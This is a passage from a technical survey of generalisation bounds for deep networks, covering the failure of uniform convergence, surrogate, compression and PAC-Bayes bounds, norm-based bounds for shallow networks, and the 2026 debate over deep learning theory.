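Nagarajan and Kolter's result for PAC-Bayes bounds is less decisive. Researchers usually present these bounds as one-sided, limiting only how far the test error can exceed the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that one standard way of converting them into bounds for a single network also limits how far the training error can exceed the test error, up to a constant. In the linear example, this keeps the bound above about $e^{-3/2}\approx0.22$. A bound that stays at 0.22 as the training set grows does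 not explain a test error near zero well, but it is not vacuous.

The example is unrealistic in that, with $D$ fixed, more data makes the classifier worse, because the classifier accumulates noise from more examples. Raising $n$ from 1,000 to 64,000 with the same $D$ increases the standard deviation of a new example's score from 1 to 8 and the test error to about 31%. Nagarajan and Kolter call this an artefact of letting the algorithm find the signal direction exactly. If the algorithm had to estimate that direction from data, it would make a further error that falls with $n$, and this error would dominate with enough noise coordinates.

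Their second theorem, for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and fixed random hidden weights, needs fewer noise coordinates. Training on an example $(x,y)$ changes the score at any input $z$ by $y\exp(\|(z+x)/2\|^2)$, which is larger in magnitude for inputs similar to $x$. The number of noise coordinates then has to grow only like $\ln n$. With the constants in the theorem, about 19,000 are enough for 60,000 examples when $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, so the failure does not require more input coordinates than examples.

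The theorems do not contradict the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for learning, because that result concerns guarantees that must hold for every data distribution, while the theorems concern one method on one distribution.

### Two spheres and a wide ReLU network

Both theorems rely on formulas for the learned weights, which nobody has for an ordinary trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore looked for the same failure in an experiment. Their data lay on two spheres centred at the origin in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the task was to tell which sphere a point came from. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on 4,096 to 65,536 examples, using a batch size of 64 and stopping when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

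The test error fell as $n^{-0.5}$. The bad set comes from moving every training point straight to the other sphere and swapping its label. This changes a point by only about a tenth of its length, and it turns a uniform sample from the two spheres into another uniform sample, so the new set is as typical as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in the bad set, even with about 60,000 training points.

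Plots of the decision boundary show why. Near a training point, the boundary bulges far enough that the matching point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side. Around random new points, it mostly runs between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that this is typical of very large networks. On this view, test error is low because the learned boundary is simple on a large scale, but small distortions around the training points prevent uniform convergence.

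The evidence for that conjecture is limited. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network made no errors on the test data or on the bad set, so the argument did not apply. The argument also weakens when the training set is large compared with the network, because the network then misclassifies less of the bad set. The two-sphere network had about 100 million weights, more than 1,500 for each of the 65,536 examples. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that small distortions may remain at radius 2 and would defeat a bound that must also hold for similar distributions, but they do not demonstrate this. They also do not construct a bad set for MNIST or any other real dataset.

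### How far the failure reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter make one exception, writing that uniform convergence may still work if gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Many networks in practical use are trained this way, but the exception does not solve the puzzle, because Zhang and colleagues showed that networks also generalise without regularisation.

A second limit is that the theorems concern two-sided bounds. On the bad set, the classifier has a low test error and a high training error, but a user only needs to know that the test error is not much higher than the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but note that existing techniques bound both directions and are hard to adapt to give one-sided bounds.

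Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided bound but apply it to a different predictor. For a learned predictor $f$ and any *surrogate* $g$,

$$\mathrm{err}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)=\big[\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}(g)\big]+\big[\mathrm{err}(g)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(g)\big]+\big[\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(g)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)\big].$$

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term, so the surrogate can come from a much smaller class. The other two terms need a separate argument.

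They illustrate this with strings of bits, labelled by whether ones or zeros are in the majority (with ties broken so that opposite strings have opposite labels). The learned classifier misclassifies only the opposites of its training strings. With 100 bits and 60,000 examples, its test error is below $10^{-25}$, but the two-sided uniform bound is close to 1, for the same reason as before.

The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of every training string and averages the classifiers that the learner would return if those bits were redrawn at random. On average, its test error equals that of the original classifier. But it now errs on the opposite of a training string only when the redrawn bits match the discarded ones, which has probability $2^{-k}$. The paper's formula limits the expected generalisation gap to about 0.0008 when 30 of the 100 bits are discarded, but only to 0.85 when 20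 are.

The construction uses exact knowledge of where the classifier fails. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the obvious surrogate is the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This surrogate has few weights and a good bound, but the bound transfers to the original classifier only if we show that the noise weights barely affect predictions on new examples. Once we show this, most of the explanation no longer comes from uniform convergence. Negrea and colleagues accept this, and describe their method as separating the part that uniform convergence explains from the part that it does not. They do not say how to find a surrogate for a trained deep network.

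### Counting only the predictors that fit the data

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) changes the class of predictors instead. It studies linear regression with noisy labels and more coordinates than examples. An *interpolator* is a predictor that fits every training label exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent started from zero finds the interpolator with the shortest weight vector.

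The inputs have a few signal coordinates and a huge number of junk coordinates with total variance $\lambda$. With so many junk coordinates, the junk parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular. The shortest interpolator uses the junk coordinates to absorb the label noise, and this has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. On the signal coordinates, it behaves like a predictor trained with weight decay of strength $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $n$, its squared test error approaches the lowest possible value, which is 1 when the label noise has variance 1.

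Uniform convergence over all weight vectors no longer than the interpolator fails here. The interpolator's squared length grows like $n/\lambda$, and the largest difference between test and training error over these vectors grows without limit, like $\sqrt{n/\lambda}$.

Restricting the class to typical outputs of the algorithm does not help either. The proof is simplest when there are no signal coordinates, so the labels are pure noise. If the algorithm trains on the same data with the sign of every input reversed, its predictor gives the right label $y$ on each reversed input and therefore predicts $-y$ on the original one. Its squared error on the original training set is $(2y)^2$, which averages 4, while its test error is close to 1. A two-sided bound on the gap between training and test error must therefore be at least 3, although the gap for the predictor trained on the original inputs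 is 1.

The predictor that causes the problem does not fit the original training data, so Zhou and colleagues consider only predictors with zero training error, as in the earlier, sharper bound for finite classes, which had $n$ in place of $\sqrt n$. They prove that the worst test error among such predictors whose weight vectors are at most $\alpha$ times as long as the shortest one approaches exactly $\alpha^2$. With a vector 10% longer than necessary, the test error is at most 1.21 in the limit. Low norm and zero training error together guarantee a good predictor, though neither is enough alone.

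Such a bound has to be extremely tight, because one that is too large by even a factor of 2 would not establish the result. Zhou and colleagues note that an existing general theorem has the right form, but with a factor of $200{,}000\ln^3 n$ where they need 1. At $n=60{,}000$ that factor is about 270 million.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the approach to interpolators from any class of linear predictors on Gaussian data. They measure the class by its *Gaussian width*, the average, over random Gaussian vectors, of the largest inner product between the vector and a member of the class. This measure is similar to Rademacher complexity. Their theorem confirms the $\alpha^2$ prediction for general Gaussian data and also covers interpolators with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

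Restricting a bound to predictors that fit the data does not make it useful for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. If we reverse the sign of the classifier's signal weights and keep its noise weights, the new weight vector has the same length and scores about $-4+32=28$ on every training example, so it fits the data. On new examples it scores about $-4\pm1$ and is almost always wrong. A bound that covers every classifier of this length with no training errors must therefore be close to 1.

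Even if we add a condition on the margin, a small increase in the allowed norm lets in weight vectors that predict badly. If we drop the signal weights and enlarge the noise weights by an eighth, the training scores are again about 36. This weight vector is only 6% longer than the original, but its test error is one half. In Zhou and colleagues' problem, a small excess in norm increases the test error only slightly, whereas here it can raise it to one half. Both results are about linear predictors, so we don't know which problem trained deep networks resemble more.

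### Stability, and the discussion in 2026

Nagarajan and Kolter suggested looking beyond uniform convergence, for example to algorithmic stability, which measures how much the learned predictor depends on any one training example. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) cite Nagarajan and Kolter's argument as a reason to do so. In their theory, the average of the individual examples' gradients determines each training step. When many examples have similar gradients, those gradients add up, and removing any one example changes little. The network can only memorise an example whose gradient points in a direction no other example shares. They describe weight decay as a constant pull towards zero that only the shared directions overcome, which would also explain why explicit regularisation might restore uniform convergence.

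The linear classifier fits this account. All 1,000 examples move the signal weights in the same direction, while each adds its own noise. If we leave one example out of training, its score falls from about 36 to about 4, so the classifier still gets it right. The classifier is therefore stable on typical examples, but it is not uniformly stable. On a noise-reversed copy of the omitted example, the score goes from $-28$ to about 4, which flips the prediction. A stability argument for this problem has to average over inputs drawn from the data source and ignore the worst-case input.

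Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, leaves open whether future bounds should modify uniform convergence or replace it, and suggests making more assumptions about the data distribution. Views of the field were harsher in the 2026 debate that followed *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, and LawrenceC's sequel treated Nagarajan and Kolter's results as a second fatal blow. That judgement holds for the particular norm-based bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter measured at small batch sizes. It goes too far for uniform convergence in general, because their theorems cover only two-sided bounds, and Zhou and colleagues had shown by 2020 that a narrower form can succeed where the two-sided form fails.

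The verdict also depends on what counts as theory. In the post, "theory" means the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to deep networks and derive bounds that explain their behaviour, according to the show notes of LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast that narrates posts from the site. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is emerging, but they mean one that describes important properties of the training process and of a network's internal representations. Work cited in that paper helped persuade LawrenceC to give more credit to the theory of very wide networks.

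## Bounds that give usable numbers by other routes

The norm product allows for an input that every layer stretches as far as it can, but real inputs are rarely stretched that much. Several kinds of bound replace the product with something smaller, and some come close to the measured test error. However, each of them either covers a different predictor from the one that training produced, needs extra data, or applies only to shallow networks.

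### Measuring noise on the training data

In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues measured how a trained network responds to noise on its own training inputs, instead of assuming the worst case. As Bazinet and colleagues summarise it, the work linked each layer's robustness to perturbation with the length of the model's description. If a layer tolerates noise, we can store it imprecisely, which shortens the description, and few networks have short descriptions.

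A random projection shows the link. Take an $h\times h$ weight matrix $W$, and choose $k$ matrices $A_1,\dots,A_k$ of random signs before seeing the data. Store only the $k$ numbers $\langle A_t,W\rangle$, where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up. Then rebuild the layer as

$$\widehat W=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^k\langle A_t,W\rangle A_t.$$

On average $\widehat W$ equals $W$. For an input $x$, the squared length of the error $\widehat Wx-Wx$ is about $h\|W\|_F^2\|x\|^2/k$. Let $\mu$ be the ratio $\|Wx\|/(\|W\|_F\|x\|)$, which is large when the layer passes on the signal better than noise. To keep the length of the error below $\varepsilon\|Wx\|$, we need $k$ to be about $h/(\mu^2\varepsilon^2)$ numbers.

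For the identity matrix of width 1,024, $\mu$ is $1/32$. With $\varepsilon=1/2$ we would need 4.2 million numbers, more than the matrix has entries. For a matrix of the same width with $\mu=1/2$ on every training input, 16,384 numbers are enough. The later layers carry the error to the output, and we can measure how much they enlarge it instead of bounding the growth by the product of their spectral norms.

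A guarantee of this kind covers only the compressed network, because the original might agree with it on the training inputs and differ on new ones. In 2019, Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma proved a bound for the trained network itself, using the lengths of the hidden signals and the sizes of the derivatives between layers. Such a proof also has to show that these measurements carry over to new inputs.

### Networks with short descriptions

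We can also drop the norms completely. Before seeing the data, assign every predictor $f$ in a countable class a probability $P(f)$, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each one with failure probability $\delta P(f)$. These add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

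The class can be as large as we like, even all possible computer programs, because the bound depends on it only through $P(f)$, the prior probability of the predictor $f$ we end up with. Wilson recommends giving shorter programs higher probability. If we can store $f$ in a file of $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(f))$ is at most $C\ln2+2\ln C$. The architecture and anything else fixed before training don't count towards $C$.

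With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the file can be at most about 1,400 bits, or 177 bytes, to keep the penalty to 0.10. Storing a million weights at one bit each would give a penalty of 2.6.

Researchers get down to such sizes by training in a *random subspace*. They write the weights as $w=w_0+Rz$, where the random starting point $w_0$ and the random matrix $R$ are fixed in advance. Training adjusts only the short vector $z$, which they then round to a few values and compress. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this method in 2022. Wilson reports that they bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters at 16.6%, and that the bound holds with at least 95% probability.

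Language models are harder to bound because their loss has no upper limit and the words in a document depend on one another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as independent examples. Compressing only with low-rank updates to the weight matrices gave vacuous bounds on the error in predicting the next token, but combining such updates with subspace training gave non-vacuous bounds for models with over 800 million parameters. These bounds improved as the models grew. Because they apply to heavily compressed models, they do not disprove the claim that larger models are simply better at regurgitating their training data, although the paper concludes that they do.

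*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that earlier bounds were non-vacuous only for versions of GPT-2 compressed so heavily that they produced ungrammatical text. Those bounds also counted documents as data points, which kept $n$ small because there are far fewer documents than tokens. The 2024 paper counts tokens instead and reports non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

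Hoeffding's inequality extends to dependent terms, such as the losses on successive tokens, if we compare each term with its expected value given everything before it. A bound proved this way limits the error on freshly drawn next tokens after the contexts in the training text, not the error on new documents.

### Randomised networks

PAC-Bayes theory, which gave the second proof of the spectral bound, can also produce numbers directly. For a prior $P$ fixed in advance and any posterior $Q$ over networks, the version that Bazinet and colleagues use is

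$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the proof of the spectral bound, the noise depends on worst-case norms. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy instead used gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound over Gaussian posteriors with a separate mean and variance for each weight. Weights that the predictions don't depend on can take a lot of noise, which brings the posterior closer to the prior. Their bound was non-vacuous for networks trained on MNIST and vacuous for networks trained on noisy labels, as it should be.

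This guarantee is for a randomised predictor, which draws a new network from $Q$ each time it classifies an image. Later work made the bounds much tighter by learning the prior from part of the training set. Bazinet and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 20% of the MNIST training data, centred the prior on it, and fitted the posterior on the rest. The test error was 0.82% and the bound 2.28%. For CIFAR-10, where they used 60% or 70% of the data for the prior, the test error was 11.33% and the bound 14.04%.

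The divergences were only 4.68 and 1.62, so the posterior barely moved from the prior. With about 35,000 examples left and 99% confidence, a divergence of 4.68 gives a penalty of 0.015, and a divergence of zero would give 0.012. Nearly all the learning happened before the part of training that the theorem covers, so the remaining examples serve much like a held-out test set.

### Certifying the trained network through a surrogate

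Bazinet and colleagues wanted a number for the network people actually use, with no change to how it was trained. They pair the trained network $f$ with a simpler surrogate $h$ that has a good bound of its own. If $f$ mislabels an input, then either $h$ mislabels it too or the two disagree. Therefore

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathrm{err}(h)+\Pr[f(x)\ne h(x)].$$

Estimating the disagreement requires only unlabelled inputs that neither network trained on. Negrea and colleagues split the error in a similar way but had no general method for finding a surrogate for a deep network. This approach allows any surrogate and measures experimentally how well it matches the network.

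Several kinds of surrogate have been tried, including some from *sample compression*. If a training procedure would return the same predictor from a small subset of the examples, the remaining examples act as test data, and the bound needs a penalty only for the number of subsets that could have been chosen. For a predictor that depends on 100 of 50,000 examples, the penalty is about 0.086 at 99% confidence. The simplest surrogate was a network of the same architecture trained on a random subset.

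The table gives error rates in percent. Every bound holds with 99% probability.

| Bound | Predictor it covers | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model compression | compressed | 0.89 | 2.45 | 14.95 | 20.15 |
| Optimised PAC-Bayes | randomised | 0.82 | 2.28 | 11.33 | 14.04 |
| Partition of the input space | trained | 0.50 | 86.55 | 5.84 | 90.58 |
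| Surrogate: model compression | trained | 0.50 | 3.45 | 5.84 | 35.06 |
| Surrogate: PAC-Bayes | trained | 0.50 | 4.83 | 5.84 | 28.13 |
| Surrogate: sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | trained | 0.50 | 3.90 | 5.84 | 57.13 |
| Surrogate: random subset | trained | 0.50 | 1.79 | 5.84 | 17.36 |

These bounds are far tighter than the norm-based bound for the same trained networks, which was in the millions or worse. The bounds for CIFAR-10 are still three to ten times the test error, and part of this gap is unavoidable. The compressed surrogate errs on 14.95% of images and the trained network on 5.84%, so they must disagree on at least 9.1%. The inequality adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, which gives a bound of at least 24% even with unlimited data. It does so although the trained network gets most of the images they disagree on right.

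The best surrogate in the table is a network trained on a random subset of the training set and tested on the rest, which gives a guarantee without using capacity or compression. If the roughly 9,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images had labels, we could test the trained network on them directly, and Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of about 7.4%. The surrogate method is therefore useful when unlabelled data is much cheaper than labelled data, but it doesn't explain why the trained network generalises.

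The method also works for small language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The surrogates were 2-kilobyte adjustments to a pretrained model. For DistilBERT, the test loss was 0.012 and the bound was 0.059. For GPT-2, the test loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152, which is only just non-vacuous.

### Distance from initialisation in two-layer networks

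One 2026 result shows that norms can still give numbers below 1 if the network is shallow. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of $h$ units. Let $w_j$ be the weights entering unit $j$, $w_j^0$ their initial values and $v_j$ the weight leaving it. Their measure is the path norm of the change:

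$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^h|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|.$$

A unit that never moves contributes nothing, and neither does a unit that the output ignores. For one output and a 1-Lipschitz activation, the bound on the gap is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{\|v\|}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^h\phi(w_j^0\cdot x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa\,\|X\|}{n}.$$

The first term is the complexity of a network whose hidden layer stays at its random starting point. The second accounts for what training changed.

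The usual proof for path norms divides each unit's weights by their length and moves the length outside the ReLU. This fails when distances are measured from a nonzero starting point. Lei and Xie instead divide the change in a unit's output by the distance its weights moved. They sort the possible distances into shells, each twice as far out as the one before, and apply the contraction inequality in each shell. Every shell has complexity at most $2\|X\|/n$. Taking the worst case over all units and shells adds only a logarithm, so the width enters this term only through $\kappa$ and a logarithm. The proof works for any Lipschitz activation. A lower bound shows that a slightly weaker version, with Frobenius norms in place of $\kappa$, is tight up to a logarithm.

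They tested the bound on two easy problems: telling ones from sevens in MNIST (13,007 images) and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The networks had up to $2^{18}$ hidden units for MNIST and $2^{17}$ for CIFAR-10, and the largest had over 200 million weights. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 at every width, and none of the earlier bounds they computed did.

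This is progress for norm-based bounds, but the tasks have two classes, so a bound below 1 may still be worse than guessing. The comparison also covers only the generalisation gap, so we have to add the training loss to bound the test loss. Training stopped once the training error fell below 10% or after a fixed number of passes, which keeps the weights close to their initial values.

The first term can also depend on the width. If the output weights keep roughly their random initial size, the term is about $s\sqrt{h/n}$, where $s$ is the typical score of the untrained network. At $h=2^{18}$ and $n=13{,}007$ this is $4.5s$, so the bound is useful at this width only because the untrained scores are small. Nobody has shown that the approach extends to deep networks without reintroducing a product over layers.

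### The complexity of one optimiser step

The class in a norm-based bound is the same whichever optimiser did the training. Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, define an *algorithmically adjusted* Rademacher complexity that does depend on the optimiser. They fix the current weights and consider the set $U$ of updates that the optimiser could make from there. For a batch of $b$ examples with gradients $g_i$, whose average over the data source is $g$, the complexity is

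$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{u\in U}\Big|\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^b\sigma_i\,(g_i-g)\cdot u\Big|.$$

It is large if some available update can line up with the noise in the gradients. The average error in estimating, from the batch, how much an update will reduce the loss is at most twice this quantity. Combined with a limit on the curvature of the loss, this bound guarantees a decrease in the expected loss after one step.

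Unlike the other bounds in this section, this one limits the progress of a single update and does not bound the test error of a trained network. It also needs fresh examples at each step. When training reuses the same dataset, the theorem describes the average loss on that dataset instead of on new data.

Rana and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with Adam on a regression problem with a three-parameter network. The optimiser with the lower complexity had the lower average loss at 86.5% to 98.4% of steps, depending on the setting. However, they picked the six settings from trial runs in which the two rankings already agreed late in training. They also fine-tuned a small adapter on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, choosing between the two optimisers every ten steps with a heuristic score that is based on the same idea but carries no guarantee. After 100 updates, the loss was 1.087,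 compared with 1.167 for Adam alone and 1.294 for gradient descent alone.

### Does a tight bound explain anything?

A bound can give a good number for reasons unrelated to why the network generalises. Zhang and Louis tested the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues by splitting each bound into its two parts.

The compressed network's training error was large and grew with the number of examples $n$ until it was close to the test error. The KL term, which measures complexity, hardly changed with $n$ on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Most of the bound's value therefore came from the errors that compression introduced, since the uncompressed networks would have had almost no training error.

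If the KL term stays the same as $n$ grows, the bound is still valid and its penalty still shrinks. But such a term does not reflect what the network learns from the extra examples. The bound explains why a crude copy of the network does about as badly on new data as on old data, but not why the original network performs well.

Their alternative looks at functions instead of weights. Draw all the network's weights at random and let $p$ be the probability that the resulting network fits the whole training set. Statisticians call $p$ the *marginal likelihood*. Take the random networks as the prior, and as the posterior take the same distribution restricted to the networks that fit. The divergence between them is exactly $\ln(1/p)$, and the training error is zero, so the PAC-Bayes formula becomes

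$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the labels are coin tosses, $p$ is typically at most $2^{-n}$, so the formula gives at least 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of guessing between two classes. For $n=10{,}000$ and $p=e^{-1000}$, it gives about 0.22.

This is the bound that separated MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in Zhang and Louis's audit. On two-class versions of these datasets, it also fell as $n$ grew, at roughly the right rate, and it rose steadily as they corrupted more of the labels. It cannot change with the optimiser or learning rate, because it involves no training.

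That is also its main weakness. Zhang and Louis estimate $p$ by treating the network as a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks that don't learn features of the data. They acknowledge that the bound may therefore measure how well the Gaussian process performs, and that it covers a randomly drawn network that fits the data, not the one that training returns.

### A limit on tight bounds

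Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for overparameterised models, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned predictor can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every learning method and every data source.

Suppose there are a million possible images, each given one of two labels by a coin toss, and the training set contains 10,000 of them. A learner that memorises the training labels and guesses the rest at random has a test error of about 0.495. A learner that happens to return exactly the true labelling, whatever data it sees, has a test error of zero.

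In both cases, the learned predictor is a random labelling that agrees with the training set. The bound is computed from the same kind of input in each, so it must give the same kind of output. To be valid in the memorisation case, it must be about 0.495 or more, which is far too large for the other case.

Bounds based on descriptions or priors avoid this by being tight for the few predictors that we favoured in advance and loose for the rest. A tight bound for a real network therefore depends on an assumption about which predictors are likely, and the theorem can't establish whether that assumption explains the network's success.

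### Simplicity or the mechanics of training

Wilson thinks it does. His argument rests on the *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others. He argues that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions because the weight settings that give those solutions take up a growing share of the space, so training is more likely to find them.

If this is right, the details of training matter less than many researchers assume. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as the usual noisy version, and others in which researchers drew random weights until some fit the data, with competitive results. The evidence from random guessing comes from easy problems, because guessing is feasible only when a random network has a reasonable chance of fitting the training set, and not when that chance is $p=e^{-1000}$.

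Simon and colleagues cite Wilson and accept that deep learning is biased towards simple functions that generalise well. They argue that the open question is how the architecture, data and training process produce this bias, and that answering it requires a theory of training. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour, checked by experiment, to rigorous worst-case bounds. They describe the statistical approach as complementary to theirs.

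The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Wilson's bound implies that if training returns a network that fits the data and has a short description, the network will generalise. Because the bound holds for any training method, it can't explain how training finds such networks.

A theory of training has not explained this either. Its clearest success so far is a rule for carrying settings such as the learning rate from small networks to large ones. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, LawrenceC finds nothing in the work behind that rule that addresses the puzzles raised by random labels and the failure of uniform convergence. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep networks minimise some precise form of complexity and, if so, whether it is program length, circuit size or a norm of the weights.
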